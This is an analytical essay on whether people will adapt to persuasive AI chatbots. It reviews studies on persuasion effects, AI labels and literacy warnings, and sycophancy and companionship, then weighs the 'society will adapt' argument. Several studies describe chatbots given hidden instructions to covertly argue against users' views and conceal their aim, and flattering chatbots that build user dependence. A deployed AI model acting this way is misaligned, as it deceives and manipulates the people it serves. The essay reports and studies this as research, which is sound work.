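Most of these effects faded. Among participants recontacted five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. A single conversation with a chatbot is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics permanently.

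### From one conversation to a whole population

These experiments paid people to have a conversation that most would never have started. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a situation closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

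Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about one point, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

One reason is that about 40% of the people in the hidden persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Adjusting for this roughly doubles the effect, to 0.068, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The remarks about basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

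The gap matters for predicting how AI will affect a country. If one voter in a hundred had an openly persuasive conversation with the full 21-point effect, the overall vote would shift by 0.21 points. If one voter in ten did, it would shift by 2.1 points, enough to decide many elections. Such conversations seem rare at present. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026.

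The experiment is good evidence that a company could not quietly sway an electorate by adding a line to its chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence that a company would fail if it trained its model to persuade, or had it argue on many topics for years. The researchers deliberately restrained their chatbot, and participants knew they were in a study.

Before the main experiment, the team also asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Some used a version instructed to present social media positively, and others used a balanced one. The first group became 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media than the second, and about 60% of the difference remained three weeks later. A chatbot could therefore weaken people's caution about another product, at least for a while, if they asked it for advice.

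### Labels, warnings and lessons

The simplest defence is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to do so since 2 August 2026. Knowing this seems to make little difference to how far people are persuaded. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between those attributed to an AI, those attributed to a human expert and those attributed to nobody.

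Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found the same in live conversations with 1,500 British adults. A chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. Almost everyone remembered the label, but 98% or 99% of people in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot anyway, so the label added no new information.

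A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. The shift among these participants fell to 6.3 points. They argued back more and thought the campaign behind the chatbot deserved harsher penalties. This supports Friestad and Wright's view that people need to recognize a persuasion attempt before they can use what they know about persuasion. But this protection depends on the campaign revealing its real instructions, which a dishonest campaign is unlikely to do.

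A general warning can reduce AI persuasion without the persuader's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced opinion change by about 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection.

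Longer lessons can work too. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a game in which players act as a language model in training. Afterwards, a chatbot asked them for money or recommended a hotel. Players had 42% lower odds of complying than people who had watched a video about the history of AI. If half of the video group complied, for example, about 37% of the players would. The study had only 274 participants, so the true effect could be much larger or close to zero.

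Resistance can also be harmful. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that ChatGPT persuaded people less if they had read that it was biased against their side. But they had told the chatbot to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to make up evidence, so the warning helped people hold on to misconceptions, much as some misinformation training makes people doubt true stories. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, which is encouraging, but they didn't test whether their warning also made people resist good advice.

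### Does resistance grow with experience?

Researchers provided these defences and measured their effects soon afterwards. Generational learning would require people to develop resistance from experience, keep it and pass it on. No published experiment seems to have followed people through months of openly persuasive conversations with AI to see whether later conversations persuaded them less. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research. It is also unclear how long a warning protects people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that disclosures may lose their effect as users get used to seeing them.

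The indirect evidence shows little sign of growing resistance. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, people with more experience of AI were about as likely to do what the chatbot wanted as people with less. Those with more experience of persuasion were more likely to do it, though people who often say yes may attract more persuaders. In the eight-week field experiment, the effect of hidden persuasion was, if anything, larger among the chatbot's heaviest users. But the weekly effects stayed close to zero throughout, so they couldn't have revealed much resistance.

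Another rough check is to compare experiments over time. In the 2025 experiments on 19 models, the most persuasive ordinary version of GPT-4o moved British adults by 11.8 points. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's July 2026 experiment, when the public had much more experience with chatbots, a newer model moved British adults by 12.6 points. If people are becoming more resistant, better models may be hiding it. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which people were easy to persuade, so comparing the two figures can't show whether resistance has changed.

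We know even less about age. These large experiments recruited adults, and no generation has yet grown up with ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether AI's advantage over human persuaders varied with 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded. Only two made a clear difference. The advantage was smaller among people who already agreed with the message, and somewhat smaller among those who knew more about the issue. The second result is a reason to teach people about particular subjects, but it doesn't show that anyone had learned to resist AI.

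People also get poor feedback on whether they were misled, as detectives do when they try to spot lies. In the contest with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether people thought the persuader had made things up (r = 0.05). People who can't tell which conversations misled them can learn little from having more of them.

### Maynard's Trojan horse

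*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) suggests a reason experience might not help much. Maynard starts from epistemic vigilance, which Mercier and his colleagues described as the ability to judge what others tell us. People look for reasons to doubt a speaker, such as hesitation or a commission on the sale. A person who speaks fluently about a difficult subject has usually thought about it, but a language model is just as fluent when it is wrong. It is also patient and helpful without giving anything up, and it has no visible stake in what the user believes, although the company that runs it may have one.

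Maynard calls these features "honest non-signals." The chatbot really is fluent and helpful, but we can't infer from these qualities what we would infer from them in a person. Because the conversation looks like help rather than salesmanship, users may never think to apply what they know about persuasion. They may even ask the chatbot whether an argument is any good instead of checking it themselves. Maynard speculates that educated users could be more vulnerable than others, because they use AI more and trust themselves to notice its mistakes.

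Maynard says nobody has tested this hypothesis directly. The experiments on warnings fit it fairly well, since reminding people of the chatbot's purpose made them more careful. But they also suggest it can't be the whole explanation, because about half of the effect remained when people had read the chatbot's instructions, and Lin's voters changed their minds even though they knew its aim. Many people may have checked the arguments and found them convincing. The hypothesis is more useful for explaining everyday advice, where nobody has announced an attempt to persuade.

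Maynard argues that people became sceptical of advertising during the twentieth century, and that they could also learn to judge AI if its mistakes were obvious enough to learn from. But he thinks many of its mistakes are not obvious enough for that.

### Flattery, attachment and reliance

A chatbot can also influence people without arguing for anything. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like agreement. Maynard cites work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues asked people to discuss personal conflicts with either a flattering chatbot or a more neutral one. Those who were flattered became more convinced that they were right and less willing to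 make up with the other person. They also trusted their chatbot more and were more eager to use it again.

Users who received worse advice came away more satisfied, which is the reverse of what learning requires. Flattery from chatbots may also affect users' relationships with other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,400 American adults, split into four groups. Over three weeks, people in three of the groups had 12 conversations about personal problems with a chatbot, which was flattering for one group, neutral for another and challenging for the third. The fourth group used no chatbot. In the experiment, flattery made dealing with people seem harder and less rewarding.

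The best sign that people get used to AI comes from research on companionship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that tried to build a relationship with the user and chatbots that avoided one. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking version more engaging by 11 percentage points. Its appeal declined over the month, but ratings of its helpfulness stayed stable. The decline resembles the way FarmVille players got bored, but it isn't necessarily resistance, since people can tire of a chatbot's affection and still follow its advice.

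Heavy reliance is harder to study, because lonely people may use chatbots more. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 adults for four weeks. The heaviest daily users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. Maynard describes a study of 666 people by Michael Gerlich (2025) in which frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking. Neither correlation shows that AI was the cause. But if heavy use does weaken people's habit of checking what they hear, experience could make them easier to persuade.

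### Young users

Teenagers already use chatbots for company as well as information. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly. About a third of users had discussed something important with a companion instead of a person.

Chatbots also seem to be getting more intimate. Martin Hilbert, a communication researcher, and five students audited 59 chatbots and found that the bots increasingly expressed emotions or claimed to disclose things about themselves, according to UC Davis. Hilbert thinks this encourages users to reveal more data. His colleague Jingwen Zhang tested a chatbot that used jokes and other persuasive techniques to get people to walk more, and it worked better than plain reminders. Zhang had told all the participants it was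 a chatbot, but some still reported thinking they were texting a person.

There is little evidence on how easily chatbots change young people's minds. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations still affected moral judgements about two weeks later. It followed only 47 people, with an average age of 22 or 23, and had no older group for comparison.

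Half of the teenagers in the Common Sense survey said they didn't trust information or advice from AI companions. Those aged 13 and 14 were more trusting than those aged 15 to 17, which could mean that teenagers learn caution from experience, or that older teenagers are more sceptical of everything. The survey can't show whether the distrustful teenagers are any harder to persuade.

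## Can "society will adapt" serve as a safety assumption for persuasive AI?

So far, there is little evidence that experience makes people harder for AI to persuade. But many people who write about AI's risks, including some AI developers, expect society to adapt. Some mean only that adaptation will reduce the harm. The adaptation assumption goes further by treating future adaptation as a reason to accept the risk without other protection.

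### Who relies on adaptation?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sometimes comes close to the bolder view. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that society "adapts quickly" and that people can adapt to almost anything. On OpenAI's podcast the same month, he predicted that some people would form unhealthy one-sided attachments to AI and that "society will have to figure out new guardrails" (Freedman, 2025, *OpenAI CEO says his kids will 'never be smarter than AI'*). In July 2025, he told the podcaster Theo Von that people who grow up with a new technology are "always fluent".

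Altman said this about jobs, and being fluent with a tool doesn't make anyone resistant to persuasion. A teenager can be fluent in TikTok and still lose hours a day to it. Young Americans who grew up online also did worse than older people at spotting false headlines.

Altman also doesn't propose to rely on adaptation alone. He says researchers should first solve the alignment problem, making sure AI systems act on what people want over the long term, and only then should companies make superintelligence cheap and widely available. But his example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which he says exploits something in the brain that overrides people's long-term preferences. That example is awkward for his view that society adapts quickly, because people have had many years to get used to those feeds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman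 is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be.

Altman sounded less confident that October when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him for *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He said that if the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from those conversations, it might subtly convince everyone of something without anybody intending it. He found this scarier than the two dangers he said most people who think about AI safety worry about, which are bad people using AI to do harm and AI deliberately taking over. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade", and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

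OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published three weeks later, describes two schools of thought. In one, AI develops like earlier technologies, so society has a chance to adapt and ordinary policy works. In the other, superintelligence spreads faster than any earlier technology, and adapting in the normal way may be difficult. OpenAI placed the AI of late 2025 roughly in the first school and argued that most uses of it needed little extra regulation. It therefore used adaptation as a reason for lighter rules, but it also said that either future would require a "resilience ecosystem" like the software, standards and emergency teams that make up cybersecurity.

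*Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba's essay for the OpenAI Foundation, moves further from the assumption that society will adapt. Zaremba writes that "no general purpose technology ever made itself safe" and uses electricity as an example. After Edison's power station opened in Manhattan in 1882, electricity caused fires and killed workers and bystanders, and some cities debated giving it up. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and a national code made it safe.

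### Is AI a normal technology?

The phrase "normal technology" comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, because people and organizations can only change their habits so fast. Electric motors did little for productivity until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

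Slow adoption gives society time to adapt when the harm depends on the same changes that make adoption slow. An employer may have to reorganize a department before AI is much use, but a chatbot can change someone's mind in one evening. Altman told Cowen that a tenth of the world would use ChatGPT that week, less than three years after its release.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that in many tests of AI persuasion, participants have nothing at stake because they only have to say whether they believe a claim. Other tests involve a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly. Such tests provide little evidence about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

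The 2026 contest between AI and champion debaters is some evidence against this prediction but doesn't refute it. Although AI won, participants had nothing to lose by changing their opinions, and those in the related donation experiment could give away at most £1. A fair comparison is also hard to define. Narayanan and Kapoor aren't sure how much allowance to make for human limits such as impatience, and AI lost its advantage over the debaters when it had to write at human speed and length. But a company that wants to persuade people has no reason to slow its chatbot down.

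Even if the prediction holds, people can come to serious harm without knowingly acting against their interests. The doctors who believed Purdue's sales representatives thought opioids would help their patients. Someone can cause this kind of harm by changing what people think is good for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media went worse than transport. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. The causes of social media's harms are extremely hard to identify, and regulators have been slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, and persuasion surely belongs with social media. They want governments to prepare for harm before it happens by funding research, requiring companies to report failures and protecting whistleblowers.

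### The best case for adaptation

The most direct argument that people will cope with persuasive AI is a blog essay, *Always Account for Adaptation* (2026). Its author remembers stocking up on beans in Helsinki in early March 2020, convinced that society would never respond to COVID in time. Most societies did respond, often aggressively, and hospitals mostly avoided being overwhelmed. The author argues more generally that people who predict disaster tend to imagine that society won't change in response to a new danger.

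On this view, people will discount persuasive arguments once they know that AI can produce one for anything. Probability theory shows why they should. Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true. Human experts would find a convincing argument for it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. Hearing such an argument from them should raise her confidence to about 63%. If an AI can find a convincing argument 95% of the time whether or not the claim is true, hearing one should leave her confidence at 30%.

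This is how a careful reasoner would respond, but participants in the persuasion experiments often changed their minds even when they knew a chatbot was arguing for one side. Some may have been right to, since a chatbot can present true facts they hadn't heard. But participants were poor at telling when it had made things up.

The essay also predicts that rival AIs will expose one another. By the time one group's AI has made its case, listeners will have heard the other group's, or they can ask the AI on their own phone. The essay compares this to Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that supposedly swung an American presidential election. Experts mostly doubt that it did, partly because many other groups were using similar tactics.

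Competition works well as a safeguard when rivals want people to believe different things, as political parties do, but less well when they share an interest. Cigarette manufacturers competed fiercely for smokers in 1954, but the main ones still signed the same statement disputing the link with cancer. AI companies may compete over almost everything and still all benefit if users enjoy flattery or think heavy use is harmless.

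Finally, trust may move to sources that have earned it. People already rely more on friends, experts and their own experience than on clever arguments, and text has always been easy to fake. If convincing video becomes as easy to fake, they can stop trusting clips from strangers and go back to news organizations that send reporters. The author thinks competing superintelligences would then try to win trust by producing real evidence. One drawback of distrusting strangers' clips would be that ordinary people could no longer use smartphone videos to show the world what is happening around them.

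A reader replied below the essay that many people don't know what AI can do, so they have no reason to become suspicious. The reader had watched a streamer play an AI-generated quiz and praise the writing, while only one other person in the chat seemed to notice that AI had written it. The reader added that popular Reddit posts can stay popular even after a commenter points out that they are AI-generated. These are anecdotes, but they show a real gap in the argument, because adaptation requires ordinary users to become more careful, not just people who write essays about AI.

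### When adaptation could fail

*Always Account for Adaptation* says adaptation could fail if AI's abilities are secret, concentrated in few hands and very sudden. For example, one person with a modern image generator in 2010 could have fooled a lot of people. It argues that such an advantage would rarely last, because using it aggressively would reveal it. But secrecy, concentration and suddenness tend to go together, so all three are more likely to occur at once than if they were independent. If each had an independent 20% chance, all three would occur together less than 1% of the time. If the first still had a 20% chance but made the second 60% likely, and those two made the third 60% likely, the figure would be about 7%.

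The accidental persuasion Altman describes doesn't fit this description of failure very well, which makes it more worrying. It requires concentration, because most people have to be talking to the same model, but it could happen slowly and without secrecy. The company might not know what people were learning from its model, so a rival or whistleblower would have no plot to expose.

COVID is also a favourable example for adaptation because people fell ill within days of infection and governments could count the patients in hospital. According to the essay itself, people react when a danger "really, immediately does matter", and the harm from smoking was not immediate. Governments also carried out much of the COVID response, closing businesses and paying for vaccines. The response is therefore good evidence that societies can act quickly in an emergency, but not that they can do without collective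 action.

### Four premises

The adaptation assumption is easier to assess as an argument with separate premises:

1. Past societies adapted to harmful technologies.
2. Persuasive AI is similar enough to those technologies.
3. Resistance to it will form fast enough.
4. The harm in the meantime will be bearable and reversible.

The conclusion that we can accept the risk without other protection depends on all four premises, so someone can find each premise quite likely and still have little reason to accept the conclusion. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true when the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 41%.

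The first premise is true if adaptation includes deliberate efforts to reduce harm, but the safety assumption needs past societies to have become safe without them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives smoking and pedestrian accidents in Britain as examples of successful adaptation. It says that some adaptation happens spontaneously, but that it usually benefits from deliberate effort, such as speed limits and road safety campaigns. There is little sign that societies became safe from tobacco, opioids, gambling machines or cars without such efforts.

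The second premise is more open to dispute. People have dealt with salespeople, preachers and politicians for thousands of years, and most attempts at mass persuasion have small effects. Chatbots also use familiar methods, mainly facts and arguments. But Bernardi and colleagues point out that the harms of AI are often far more indirect and unpredictable than those of smoking. If a voter's opinions shift over 200 conversations about other subjects, no one, including her, can say which conversation caused the shift.

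### When the persuader shapes the judge

People learn to avoid a product by noticing that it harms them, and they use their existing beliefs to decide what counts as harm. Persuasive AI can change those beliefs, which is another way it differs from cigarettes. Someone who wonders whether she relies too much on a chatbot may well ask the chatbot, whereas smokers in the 1950s could ask a doctor whether smoking was dangerous.

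The research organization Forethought describes two versions of this problem in *AI for AI for Epistemics*. In "epistemic misalignment", tools meant to help people think steer them away from the truth in ways they can't detect. In "trust lock-in", people come to depend on an untrustworthy tool, which keeps its position partly by recommending itself over rivals. Another Forethought essay compares such self-reinforcing loops to cults that cut members off from sceptical friends. AI could add a further loop, because companies train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote.

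Researchers may also find the harm hard to detect. Doll and Hill could compare lung cancer patients with other patients because plenty of people didn't smoke heavily. If nearly everyone consults the same few models, and those models all push opinion in the same direction, there may be no comparable unaffected group. Researchers could still question the models directly, compare them with older versions, or ask volunteers to give up chatbots for a few months, but someone would first have to suspect a problem.

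The best reply to this worry is that AI can also make people better at judging claims. Forethought imagines tools that trace a claim to its source, show how often a speaker has been right, and highlight language that is persuasive but potentially misleading. A reader commenting on the essay adds that finding out what is true is mostly clerical checking, which people rarely have time for and AI could do cheaply. There is already some evidence that AI can help, since chatbots have persuaded some people to doubt conspiracy theories they believed.

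*Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* doubts that people would choose the right tools. A trustworthy AI needs time to build a record of being right, and there may not be enough time if progress is very fast. Many users might also prefer an AI that comforts them. The author was 70% confident that people's ability to agree on what is true would break down severely during an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI progress. But the author later described much of the essay's language as overly dramatic, put only 30% confidence in its specific claims, and added that tools like Forethought's could probably prevent a collapse if society adopted them.

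One commenter gave a further reason for optimism. People's wild beliefs are mostly about things that hardly affect their lives, such as the age of the Earth, and they get practical matters right, such as which side of the road to drive on. The commenter added that people can rely on experts without repeating their experiments, because others can examine the experts' reasoning and warn everyone if it is bad.

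How much AI can help therefore depends on whether anyone can check the answer. Forethought expects few problems with checking forecasting tools, since everyone eventually finds out whether a forecast was right. It is much harder to test whether an explanation has clarified a difficult idea or only feels satisfying. AI checkers should be good at catching an invented statistic but much worse at noticing that a chatbot has gradually made someone more suspicious of her friends.

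Forethought recommends making tools open to inspection to stop them from exploiting people's trust. It also suggests that organizations with better incentives but less money could test the tools that richer companies build. This might work well, but somebody has to set it up and pay for it.

### How fast would resistance have to form?

Graham warned that new addictions might arrive faster than customs could form to resist them. Forethought similarly argues that people adapt "at human speed", while AI will change what they see and hear much faster. Whether people can still adapt depends on how quickly they learn and how much of what they learn stays useful as AI changes.

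Let *R* be a population's resistance to the persuasive products it currently faces, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). People learn at a rate *a*, so in the absence of any change in the products, resistance grows by *a*(1 − *R*) a year. Products change *λ* times a year on average, and each change leaves a share *k* of existing resistance useful. The average yearly loss is therefore *λ*(1 − *k*)*R*. In the long run, gains and losses balance when

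*R\** = *a* / (*a* + *λ*(1 − *k*)).

If people already exposed to AI learn nothing, resistance grows only as resistant young people replace older ones. With about 60 years of adulthood, *a* is then roughly 1/60. If people of all ages learn, *a* might instead be 0.5, which would close about 39% of the gap to full resistance in a year without changes. The table assumes that each change leaves 90% of resistance useful (*k* = 0.9).

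| Average time between changes | Only new generations learn (*a* = 1/60) | All ages learn (*a* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 77% | 99% |
| 5 years | 45% | 96% |
| 1 year | 14% | 83% |
| 1 month | 1% | 29% |

If products change only every 20 years, generational learning eventually works fairly well. If they change every year, generational learning leaves people with 14% of full resistance, even though each change makes only a tenth of what they know useless. When people of all ages learn, they can reach 83% even with yearly changes. Society's adaptation to persuasive AI would therefore have to come from adults learning quickly, because waiting for a wiser generation would take too long.

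A population that starts with no resistance has 27% of full resistance after 20 years, and is only about halfway to the 77% after 32. So the first generation of users can get very little protection even when the long-run average looks reassuring.

The model treats everyone as equally resistant, assumes that every young adult arrives with full resistance, and ignores laws and the possibility that people learn the wrong lesson. It assumes that people never forget. If resistance also fades with a half-life of one year, the 83% falls to 39%, and experiments on misinformation training suggest that some lessons fade faster than that. The model also treats product changes as random, but a company has the most reason to change a technique when people have learned to resist it.

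The results depend heavily on *k*, which nobody has measured for AI. If each yearly change made half of people's resistance useless instead of a tenth, quick learners would reach only 50%. AI companies release new models more than once a year, but a new model doesn't necessarily persuade people in a new way. If chatbots keep persuading mainly by supplying many facts, a habit of checking them could stay useful for decades. A move from typed answers to a trusted voice companion might make much more of that resistance useless.

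Some evidence suggests that people learn quickly. Web users soon learned to avoid looking at banners, and a short warning roughly halved AI persuasion. But researchers supplied that warning, so it supports a high value of *a* for a society that teaches its members about AI, not for one that waits for them to find out.

### Harm in the meantime

Supporters of adaptation can make a good case that most of the harm is reversible. In the experiments that tracked participants over time, most of the effect on their opinions disappeared within months. Someone who comes to believe something false can change her mind again, unlike a smoker with lung cancer, who can't undo 30 years of smoking. Strict limits would also do some harm, because the same technology corrects misconceptions and explains medical test results.

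Some consequences last longer than the beliefs that caused them. The winner of an election usually stays in office even if voters later regret their choice. A person who cuts off her family on a chatbot's advice may not be able to repair the relationship. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some risks from AI could cause permanent damage if society leaves them unchecked even temporarily.

Harm that looks small on average can also be severe for a minority. Altman told Cowen that AI-induced psychosis was "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing", and referred to a few basis points of people who are close to losing touch with reality. With a tenth of the world using ChatGPT each week, one basis point (a hundredth of 1%) of users would be about 80,000 people. Altman was confident that OpenAI could protect them, and the company had already restricted what ChatGPT would say. That response is sensible,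 but it relies on a company changing its product rather than on users becoming more resistant.

Nobody can say whether the total harm from waiting would be bearable, partly because the people harmed would not be the ones who decide to wait. The fourth premise is therefore a judgement about fairness as well as a prediction.

### Planning instead of waiting

People who reject the assumption that society will adapt may still think adaptation is essential. Bernardi and colleagues argue that restricting AI models will become less effective as more developers can afford to build them. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to reduce the harm that a given AI ability causes once people have it.

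They divide the ways of doing this into three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or more costly, defence stops that use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed. The table lists some of their examples for election manipulation alongside similar measures for tobacco.

| | Election manipulation with AI | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make election interference a crime; require proof that an account belongs to a person | Ban advertising and sales to children |
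| Defend | Teach the public about AI content; record where photos and videos come from | Print warnings; ban the word "light" |
| Remedy | Investigate impartially; in extreme cases, hold the election again | Help smokers quit; let victims sue |

Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections, so some of these remedies have precedents. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by one of the paper's authors, applies the same scheme to fraudulent emails. Police can punish the senders, better filters and public warnings can stop people from falling for the emails, and insurance can repay those who lose money.

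Planned measures can fail too, so Bernardi and colleagues recommend a repeated cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response and measuring whether it works. The last step is especially important for persuasion. Labelling chatbots as AI, a seemingly obvious defence, hardly reduced persuasion in experiments, so a government that required labels without testing them might wrongly think it had solved the problem.

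In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when an AI ability requires a world-class computing cluster and when it runs on a powerful laptop. The buffer is often only a couple of years because the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly, even as the cost of building the most advanced AI keeps rising. During that time, society knows what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous ability or by forecasting it earlier.

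Toner is writing about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the idea applies less neatly to persuasion. Researchers have already brought a small, publicly downloadable model up to about the persuasiveness of an earlier version of GPT-4o, so the buffer for that level of persuasion has run out. A buffer also offers little protection against Altman's accidental persuasion, because it exists only while few people can use the most advanced models. If a company releases its newest model to hundreds of millions of people on the first day, and the model itself persuades them, the public has no time to prepare.

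Toner doesn't claim that buffers will be enough. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She is also less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

Preparing has wide support. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026) says the report concluded that society will need layers of safeguards, better detection tools and stronger institutions. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, described the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put safeguards in place as a critical challenge. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a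 list of international research priorities, has a chapter on societal resilience.

Funding for resilience has started, but not much of it seems to be for persuasion. Zaremba reports that the OpenAI Foundation is finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. Its first four areas are biological threats, cybersecurity, AI model safety and AI's impact on young people. The last two could include research on persuasion, but the foundation does not list it as a separate area.

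Supporters of *Always Account for Adaptation* could reply that planners often prepare for the wrong thing. Before COVID, pandemic experts were wrong about masks, and governments then imposed lockdowns that earlier plans had mostly advised against. The paper argues that the people who did best kept up with the latest evidence instead of relying on old expertise. This is a good argument against a rigid plan, but people can only keep up with evidence that someone has collected. For accidental persuasion, researchers would need to record what people believe and which models they use while there are still enough people who rarely use AI to serve as a comparison group.
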